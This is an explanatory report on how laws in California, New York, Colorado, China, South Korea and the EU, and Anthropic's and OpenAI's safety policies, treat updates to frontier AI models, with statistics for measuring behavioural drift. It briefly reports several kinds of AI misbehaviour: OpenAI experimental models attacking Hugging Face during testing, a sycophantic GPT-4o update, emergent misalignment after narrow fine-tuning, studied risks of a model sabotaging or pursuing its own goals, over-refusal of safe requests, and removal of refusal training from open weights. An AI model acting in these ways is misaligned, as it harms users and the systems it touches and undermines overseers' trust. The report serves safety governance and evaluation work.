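Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A trial on a random share of ordinary customers probably doesn't fit this exception, because those customers get the model to use it. Internal use is not deployment either, so a company could use an updated model for months before the public learned anything about it. Large developers must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

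### The missing definition

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. Anyone checking whether an update needs a report therefore has to start with the developer's framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has sections on model reporting and on changes to the framework itself.

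A large developer must follow the test it has published, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may change the test, but if this materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules do more to hold developers to their commitments than to make those commitments demanding, because a developer with a vague test will rarely violate it.

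A court might not accept a developer's very narrow test for what counts as a "substantially modified version". The reporting duty applies to every such version and doesn't refer to the developer's framework, which suggests that the phrase has a meaning of its own. The law also tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer would argue that the legislature left the decision to developers by asking them to describe how they make it. That argument is weaker because it would let a developer define the duty away, but a court would probably give some weight to a reasonable test that the developer had published in advance.

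Another California statute, AB 2013, offers a possible benchmark. This 2024 law on documenting training data covers systems released since 2022. It counts an update as a substantial modification if the update materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. That definition would probably cover a change like the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. For a law about catastrophic risk, however, a change in dangerous abilities seems more relevant than a change in tone.

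It is also unclear whether adding a new system prompt or filter counts as modifying a frontier model. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include both, but it identifies frontier models by their training compute, which suggests that the model is the weights. A sensible framework would cover important changes to safeguards either way. For example, removing a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons would make the last published risk assessment misleading.

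Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they have no test for whether a modification is substantial. The civil penalties don't apply to them either.

### Complaints and official guidance

The main public complaints under SB 53 have concerned other parts of OpenAI's frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with high cyber risk, or only for one that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it.

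In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year. OpenAI had committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control, but it published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

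A developer and its critics could have a similar dispute over an update. If a framework calls for a report after a "significant capability increase", they could disagree about whether a gain of a few points on a benchmark is significant.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the case is unlikely to settle what counts as a substantial modification. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It concerns experimental models that attacked Hugging Face during testing, rather than an update OpenAI had released to customers.

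SB 53 does not expressly give any agency the power to define the phrase. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer, but the law does not require it to review the phrase. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

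Guidance could still come from California's state agencies, which Governor Gavin Newsom ordered in September to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two laws California enacted that create a state-recognised framework for AI audits. Independent auditors could eventually check whether a developer applies its test for modified models consistently.

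### Models modified by another firm

A developer that lets others download its model weights needs to know whether it must report on changes they make to the model. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter commentary on the law, asks, "modified by whom?" The technology trade association CCIA complains that SB 53 doesn't make clear that developers have no duties for versions modified by unaffiliated firms.

Under the enacted text, the report is due from the frontier developer that deploys the modified version, so the original developer shouldn't owe one for someone else's release. Whoever modified the model probably doesn't owe one either, because a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 threshold. This spares small firms a duty they could hardly meet, but it also means someone could remove the refusal training from a downloadable frontier model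 and publish the result without anyone having to report on the new risks.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version follows California on which models are covered.

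The amendments also adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The reporting duty, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, also applies to a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A model deployed before 2027 and left unchanged should therefore need no New York report, but a major update in January 2027 would require one. A developer that already publishes such reports for California should have little to add.

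For updates, the most important difference is that New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with general power to make rules under the act. The office could define "substantial modification" for every developer. Developers would probably then use the same definition in California to avoid running two tests.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

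### Colorado's decision-based rule

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to begin. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about consumers made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) said in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the law's disclosure duties by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

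The repealed act defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. It made an exception for continued learning that the firm had planned and documented in advance. Older compliance guides may still cite this test, but it has no legal force.

A law that applies to decisions does not require a test of whether an updated model still counts as the old one. If a firm uses unchanged software from 2023 to help make a covered decision in February 2027, the new law applies, so avoiding updates does not exempt the firm. The firm may, however, have to revise its documentation when an update changes how the software works.

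### China and South Korea

China requires some AI providers to keep a registration up to date. Under Article 17 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The registration follows China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and Article 24 of those rules gives the provider ten working days to amend its entry when the registered information changes. The provider can therefore check an update against its registered information without first deciding whether the update is a new model.

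South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, counts cumulative training compute, as California's law does. Its main safety duties apply to systems that reach 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. Article 32 requires firms to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, so the duty continues between releases and doesn't depend on how much the latest update changed.

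### Federal law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 called for a national framework that would limit "onerous and excessive" state AI laws, and the White House sent Congress recommendations in March 2026. KPMG said it was unclear whether the federal government would use these policies to challenge the California, New York or Illinois laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and Congress had passed no law overriding these state laws by early December 2026, so developers still have to comply with them.

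A federal law might keep much of the states' approach. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", its term for Congress writing the main state frontier laws into federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the proposal appeared alongside a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. If Congress copied the state reporting duty without defining "substantially modified", the same uncertainty would apply nationwide.

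The table compares these rules, with the EU's rule for general-purpose models in the last row.

| Law | Trigger | Compute counting | Existing models | Duty triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Original and later training, above 10^26 | No report while unchanged | Transparency report |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | No report while unchanged | Transparency report |
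| Colorado, SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | A consequential decision that the technology materially influences | No compute threshold | Covered if used for such decisions | Disclosure, documentation and consumer rights |
| China, 2022 and 2023 rules | Offering a covered service, or a change in registered information | No compute threshold | Entry must stay current | Security assessment and registration; amendment within ten working days |
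| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Training compute reaching the threshold | Cumulative, 10^26 | Covered once above the threshold | Risk management throughout the lifecycle |
| EU, AI Act | A new large pre-training run, if the provider is the same | Cumulative; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | Until 2 August 2027 if on the market before 2 August 2025 | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; safety duties if the model has systemic risk |

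## Which evaluations an update requires

An update can require new safety tests even if every law treats the result as the same model. The lifecycle test in the European Commission's guidelines determines which deadline applies. New safety tests are needed if the provider's existing evidence no longer describes the model it is about to serve.

The most detailed EU rules on this are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and the chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Under its glossary, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A signatory's assessment generally has to cover the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used version. A signatory therefore can't skip the assessment just because an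 update is another version of an old model.

### The Model Report before release

A signatory carries out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one with tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

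The signatory reports the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report includes all test results that help explain the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, the system prompt, and a description of how the available versions differ. For later updates, the most useful part is the list of foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the provider's case for accepting the risks. For example, if that case relies on the model being unable to carry out a long cyberattack unaided, the provider in effect has to test that ability again after further training.

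The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model reaches the market. Providers send it through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version immediately, with its reasons for going ahead and anything about the model that changes the wider risk picture.

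Testing takes longer than many release schedules allow. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and test methods, but OpenAI released seven GPT-6 models to developers in eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. A provider working at that pace has to test several models at once or reuse earlier results. Under the Code, a signatory need not repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate".

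### Changes that reopen the assessment

A signatory must repeat the assessment and update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the Model Report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) or affordances (what its setup lets it do) have changed or will change materially, for example through post-training, new tools or more computation per answer.
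- People use the model, or firms build it into systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, such as much better test methods.

Several of these can happen without any change to the weights. Giving a model access to a web browser or a much larger reasoning budget may be enough. A model can need a new assessment even when its provider has changed nothing, because the incident that prompts it may involve a "similar" model from another firm. After OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a rival with a model of comparable hacking ability would have had good reason to check its own report.

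CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as one that providers follow before releasing a new model or "ahead of a significant update of an existing one". This is a fair summary, but the size of an update is only a guide to which evaluations it requires, because a small update can undermine a provider's case if the case depended on one narrow fact about the model.

The deadline depends on what caused the problem.

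| Event | What a signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release, with AI Office access by then |
| A deliberate change that undermines the case for accepting the risks | Full assessment and updated report | Before the change reaches the market |
| An incident or other new information that undermines it | Full assessment and updated report | Within a reasonable time after the signatory learns of it |
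| Time passing, for the signatory's most capable models | Updated report | At least every six months, with three exemptions |

After a signatory approves an updated report internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. If it approved the report on Monday 7 December 2026, it could release the update on Tuesday and give the AI Office access the following Monday. The rule requires an assessment to exist before the release, but the AI Office may not see it until afterwards. The allowance of up to 15 business days for a late report also applies to updates.

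The rule about deliberate changes shouldn't delay an urgent repair. It applies only if the change itself undermines the case for accepting the risks, and going back to an earlier version that the provider has fully assessed would not normally do that. A provider could therefore reverse a bad update as quickly as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

The six-month rule has three exemptions. The signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the signatory has identified. The first exemption doesn't include the word "materially", so on a strict reading it would not apply after a modest round of fine-tuning that shifted the model's behaviour. The same fine-tuning might still be too small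 to trigger an immediate update.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

A signatory gets lighter treatment if it can show that a model is no more dangerous than one already known to be acceptable, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The signatory must understand well how the reference model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also either have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office.

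The signatory then makes the comparison separately for each risk. The newer model qualifies if all of the following hold:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the newer model could cause the harm.
- The newer model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
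- The signatory knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

Compressed copies and cheaper models will often qualify. Suppose a provider stores its flagship model's weights at lower precision, and the copy scores slightly worse on every test of hacking and biology. The copy probably qualifies, as long as the compression hasn't weakened its refusals. An update that improves the model's programming may qualify for biological risk but not for cyberattacks. An update that removes a filter fails the condition on known differences, even though the model's benchmark scores don't change.

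For a risk on which the model qualifies, the signatory doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for the full assessment or give them free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory also doesn't have to produce the six-monthly report. It doesn't have to publish a summary of a qualifying model's report, but it still has to write the report and justify the comparison there. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it left out.

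For these comparisons, the Code uses "model" to mean a single version. The version of a model on sale in June 2025 can therefore serve as a reference without a full assessment, but a heavily post-trained version from 2026 can't do so merely because it belongs to the same lifecycle.

### Testing between reports

Signatories must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life. These can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment. Each signatory chooses when to run them, such as after a set amount of time or training compute, at a new stage of development or when users get wider access, and must justify these trigger points in the safety framework it gives the AI Office. If a light test, an incident or monitoring after release raises concern, the signatory must test more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment.

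Monitoring after release can include feedback from users, rewards for people who report faults, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. A signatory that runs its own chat service or other system on the model must monitor the model there too. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the signatory must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards is especially useful after an update to the weights, because an evaluator who sees only the public version can't easily tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request lacks the ability or is held back by its safeguards.

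### Legacy models and providers that have not signed

The better view is that the chapter's measures don't bind a legacy model before 2 August 2027. Signing the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act's duties, and those duties haven't started for a legacy model. The Code should also be interpreted in line with the AI Office's guidance, and the Commission's guidelines extend the 2027 deadline to a legacy model's entire lifecycle. One could still argue that a signatory has already promised to apply the measures to its older models, because the chapter has no transition rule of its own and its measures don't distinguish between models by release date.

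A provider can't leave the work until that deadline, though. If a full evaluation takes 20 business days, it would have to begin by 5 July 2027 to finish by 2 August, and that would leave no time to add safeguards if the results were bad. Models released between 10 July and 1 August 2025 are legacy models under the Act, but they came out too late to serve as reference models without a full assessment.

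The Act requires every provider of a newer model with systemic risk to evaluate it, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. Signing also commits the provider to the Code's specific triggers and deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), signatories may gain more trust and possibly lower fines, but they aren't automatically presumed to comply. A provider that hasn't signed must show in its own way that it complies, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. A provider that opts out of only the safety chapter can't use the Code as evidence that it complies on safety.

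### Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. The report covers the models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It gives test results for each model, although Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together.

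Two events call for a separate analysis between Risk Reports. The first is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose catastrophic risks it has publicly analysed. The second is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research. After such a finding, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

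Analysis of any other release can wait for the next Risk Report. Because a new model is compared with every model already analysed, a small model could improve enormously on its predecessor and still need no separate analysis, as long as it stayed well below the flagship. Anthropic does publish a system card with each model release, as it noted in its first Risk Report. If it changes a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it must report any noteworthy deviations from that description, generally in a later Risk Report.

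Earlier versions of the policy used numerical thresholds. From October 2024, Anthropic called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. The time limit had previously been three months. Anthropic (2026) says it finished one round of tests three days late under that limit and chose the longer interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

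A complete rewrite in February 2026 replaced the numbers with Risk Reports and a judgement about capability. The old trigger was easier to check from a record of training compute. But a 40 percent increase in effective compute from reinforcement learning would fall far short of the fourfold threshold, however dangerous the new abilities, and only the time limit would then require an evaluation. The new trigger is rightly based on capability, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an independent review is compulsory if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Since April 2026, Anthropic must also arrange a review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one.

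### OpenAI's triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. It lists four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an AI agent that substantially advances what agents can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer fit
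- an incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model before deployment. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, such as testing by human experts. OpenAI chose automated tests partly because it can now improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs", according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

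Ordinary incremental updates are exempt, but OpenAI can't know whether an update's effect is ordinary without measuring it, so the sensible reading is that every update needs at least a quick automated check. Under a footnote, fine-tuned, distilled or compressed models normally need no extra safety measures if the original was below the "High" threshold. This exemption has become less useful as the models have improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed Astra at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High, so the exemption wouldn't cover a model distilled from Astra.

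In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on the way. The Astra announcement two weeks later still linked to the April 2025 version, but a newer one may apply to later updates.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a public summary of how the company follows the EU Code, is looser than the Code in several places. The Code's examples of grounds for an update include new tools and more computation per answer, while OpenAI mentions only further post-training as a source of changed capabilities. Under the Code, a material change in how people use the model is enough to require an update, while OpenAI's example is a change that materially increases risk. OpenAI would also skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities had not "materially" changed, but the Code allows this only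 if its capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed at all. OpenAI also says that light tests "may" follow the release of an updated model. The AI Office receives the full framework, which may be stricter. If it isn't, OpenAI could follow its own rules and still miss an update that the Code requires.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, in a comparison of company policies with the Code. If Google relies on the Code for a Gemini model, the Code's triggers apply to updates of that model regardless of the company's own framework.

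### Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6

A small step in the version number is a poor guide to the tests a release needs, as Claude Opus 4.6 shows. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised a new sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the model remained below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also analysed directly whether the model might pursue goals of its own and how well the safeguards would contain any damage.

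OpenAI first found only that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then ran further evaluations and gathered more evidence, and confirmed the level two days before the release. An early result near a threshold is a reason to run more thorough tests, even if that result is inconclusive.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest recent case of a release criticised for missing documentation. The Midas Project complained that risk tiers were missing for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI maintained that it complied with California's law. Both sides can cite OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and describes the approach to manipulation as exploratory. OpenAI also promises in the framework to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but does not say that the details will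 include the tier.

Readers can work out Astra's missing cyber tier because the definition of the top cyber tier closely matches that of the Critical level, which OpenAI had announced. They can't work out its loss-of-control tier from that announcement. Missing tiers matter for updates because OpenAI can change a model without renaming it, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026. Without a published starting tier, outsiders can't tell whether such an update has moved a model into a higher one.

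### A sequence for deciding what to test

The steps below combine the Code's triggers with lessons from these cases. They apply when the provider has signed the Code and the model has systemic risk and isn't a legacy model.

1. **Which component changed?** The change record should show whether it was the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the safeguards or the serving settings. If the weights come from a new large pre-training run, the provider has a new model and needs a full assessment and a Model Report before release. In every other case it continues with the next step.

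2. **What could the change do to the model's capabilities and behaviour?** The provider should write down its expectation before it sees any results. More reinforcement learning on programming could improve hacking, and a larger reasoning budget could improve almost everything. A prompt that only shortens answers probably adds no dangerous ability, though it may alter how the model behaves.

3. **Does the case for accepting the risks depend on a safeguard that the change affects?** Replacing a filter obviously matters. Retraining can also weaken refusals that nobody meant to touch, and a new tool may give the model a way around a filter that checks only text.

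4. **Which tests need to run again?** The provider should rerun automated tests for every risk that the change could plausibly affect, and compare the results with the last fully assessed version as well as the previous one. It can carry over an old result if it can explain why the change doesn't affect it. Some open-ended testing is necessary too, because OpenAI's standard tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. If a score rises materially, approaches a threshold or contradicts the expectation from step 2, the provider should investigate further. If the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, it needs a full assessment, with outside evaluators for each risk on which the model isn't similarly safe or safer.

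5. **Which report needs amending, and by when?** If the update undermines the case in the Model Report, the provider must finish the new assessment and report before release, then give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the report. It should check separately whether California's SB 53 requires a report and whether its own safety policy calls for one. If nothing requires an amendment, a short dated note in the change record should list the tests the provider ran, the results it carried over and its reasons. The Code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, and the note belongs with them.

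## Measuring whether an update changed the model

Training compute is a poor measure of how much an update changed a model, because updates that use little compute can have large effects. To measure the change, a provider has to test both the old and new versions. Outsiders can test them too, although they usually see only the models' answers.

### Large effects from little compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a finished model. They asked how much more compute developers would have needed to get the same result through ordinary training:

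**compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the result without the technique ÷ the model's actual training compute**

One example is Toolformer, a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but it used only about 0.1 percent of the compute of the original training. Under the Commission's one-third test, an outside firm could do more than 300 times as much fine-tuning before reaching the threshold. Other techniques needed no training at all. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute on one set of language tests, though the longer prompts made each answer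 more expensive.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a gain of 20 on arithmetic does not mean that a model is better at everything. Their examples are also old, and providers now build many of these techniques into their models from the start. The figures still show that a large improvement on a particular task can take little compute.

Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on many other kinds of questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that some questions reveal much more of this misbehaviour than others. They could predict some of this pattern from the model's internal activity on the same questions before fine-tuning. A short list of test questions could therefore miss the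 misbehaviour, and a list that exposes it in one model may not work for another.

### System prompts and refusals

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the system prompt alone by testing how five models responded to 36 requests for help with protein design under four conditions. One condition had no system prompt. The other three had prompts that gave the model the role of a senior researcher, vouched for the user's credentials, or told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help create harmful biological agents. Each model received each request five times per condition.

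Amazon Nova Pro refused no requests under the first three conditions and 86.7 percent under the last. Mistral Large 3 went from zero to 35.6 percent. The refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by less than seven percentage points across all four conditions, and both models refused every request about the more dangerous proteins. Weidener and colleagues take these consistent refusals as a sign that a filter was blocking those requests before they reached the model. The same edit can have a large effect on one service and little on another, so the text of a new prompt is not enough to predict its effect.

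More refusals do not necessarily make a model safer. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates two things that a refusal rate combines. Discriminability is how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The response criterion is the model's general reluctance to refuse, so a lower criterion means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of detail.

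The average criterion fell from 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering to 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. Effects on discriminability were smaller and less consistent. More detailed prompts also lowered the criterion but did not reliably improve discriminability.

Suppose a model's discriminability stays at 2.4, close to the study's average, while its criterion falls by that amount. By Gupta and Tanwisuth's formulas, it would refuse about 82 percent of unsafe requests instead of 74 percent, but also about 7 percent of safe ones instead of 4. Testing only unsafe requests would show just the improvement, so a comparison needs both kinds. There is less evidence for the newest models, because cost limited the tests of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28–30 requests each.

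### How many prompts a comparison needs

A provider can run the old and new versions side by side, but it needs a lot of prompts to detect a small change in a rare behaviour. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 2 percent of test prompts, and the provider wants to know whether an update has raised this to 3 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts for each version:

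**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800**

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

| Old rate | New rate | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | about 13,800 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |
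| 2% | 4% | about 1,100 |
| 2% | 7% | about 270 |

The formula assumes the results are independent. Asking 380 questions ten times each gives weaker evidence than asking 3,800 different questions once, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Giving both versions the same prompts usually helps, because differences in prompt difficulty then largely cancel out.

A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 3 percent has a 40 percent chance of giving no harmful answers to 30 prompts. The provider should therefore have to show that any increase is smaller than the limit. If both versions gave harmful answers to 2 percent of 3,800 prompts, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 0.6 percentage points either way, small enough to rule out a rise of one point.

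Equal rates can also hide changes. If an update fixes 50 harmful answers and causes 50 new ones, the total stays the same. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, measures behavioural drift as the share of requests for which two successive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so someone has to inspect these cases. The measure also misses cases where both versions answer but only the newer answer is wrong or dangerous.

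Providers usually use another language model as a judge to label thousands of answers, and the judge mislabels some of them. If it labels 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, a true rate of 2 percent harmful answers will be measured as about 3 percent. Changing the judge between model versions could therefore account for the entire measured difference between them.

Weidener and colleagues encountered a severe case when they had to replace two of their three judges for the system-prompt experiment. One replacement labelled 58 percent of the answers as non-responses, although the affected answers were often long and technical. When those labels were counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse less under the cautious prompt than under no prompt. When the researchers excluded them, it refused about twice as much under the cautious prompt as under no prompt. A provider that changes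 its judge should also use the new one to relabel the old version's answers.

### Cumulative drift and the fixed baseline

Small changes can add up here too if the provider compares each version only with the one before. Suppose it allows each update to raise the harmful-answer rate by at most one percentage point. Ten updates that each add half a point would all pass, and together they would raise the rate from 2 to 7 percent.

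If the provider had compared every version with the original, the third update would have failed, because the rate would then have been 3.5 percent. Comparing with the original also takes far fewer prompts. Detecting the whole rise from 2 to 7 percent takes about 270 prompts per version, while detecting the first half-point step takes about 13,800 and detecting the last, from 6.5 to 7 percent, takes almost 40,000.

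The baseline is the last fully assessed version, and the provider should replace it only after another full assessment. Comparing each update with the previous version, as well as with the baseline, helps identify which update caused a problem.

The provider has to keep the baseline version and the software that serves it in working order. Saved answers are enough for old questions, but developers may gradually tune a model to a test they see repeatedly. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. For a fair comparison on the fresh set, the provider must run the baseline version on it too.

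Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if the model never changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which the tester watches a stream of results and raises an alarm when they depart from a baseline. A stricter alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The paper also cites work suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for AI agents that learn after release or face users who adapt to them. This is a good reason to update the test questions, but the permitted rate of harmful answers can stay the same.

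### Comparing answers from outside

Outsiders can't inspect a model's weights, so they first tested for changes by asking the same questions at different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including maths, coding and sensitive questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4's fall partly to the model responding less to prompts that asked it to reason step by step. A lower score may therefore mean that a model still has an ability but uses it less often.

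Regular benchmark testing is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks also cover few of the ways people use a model.

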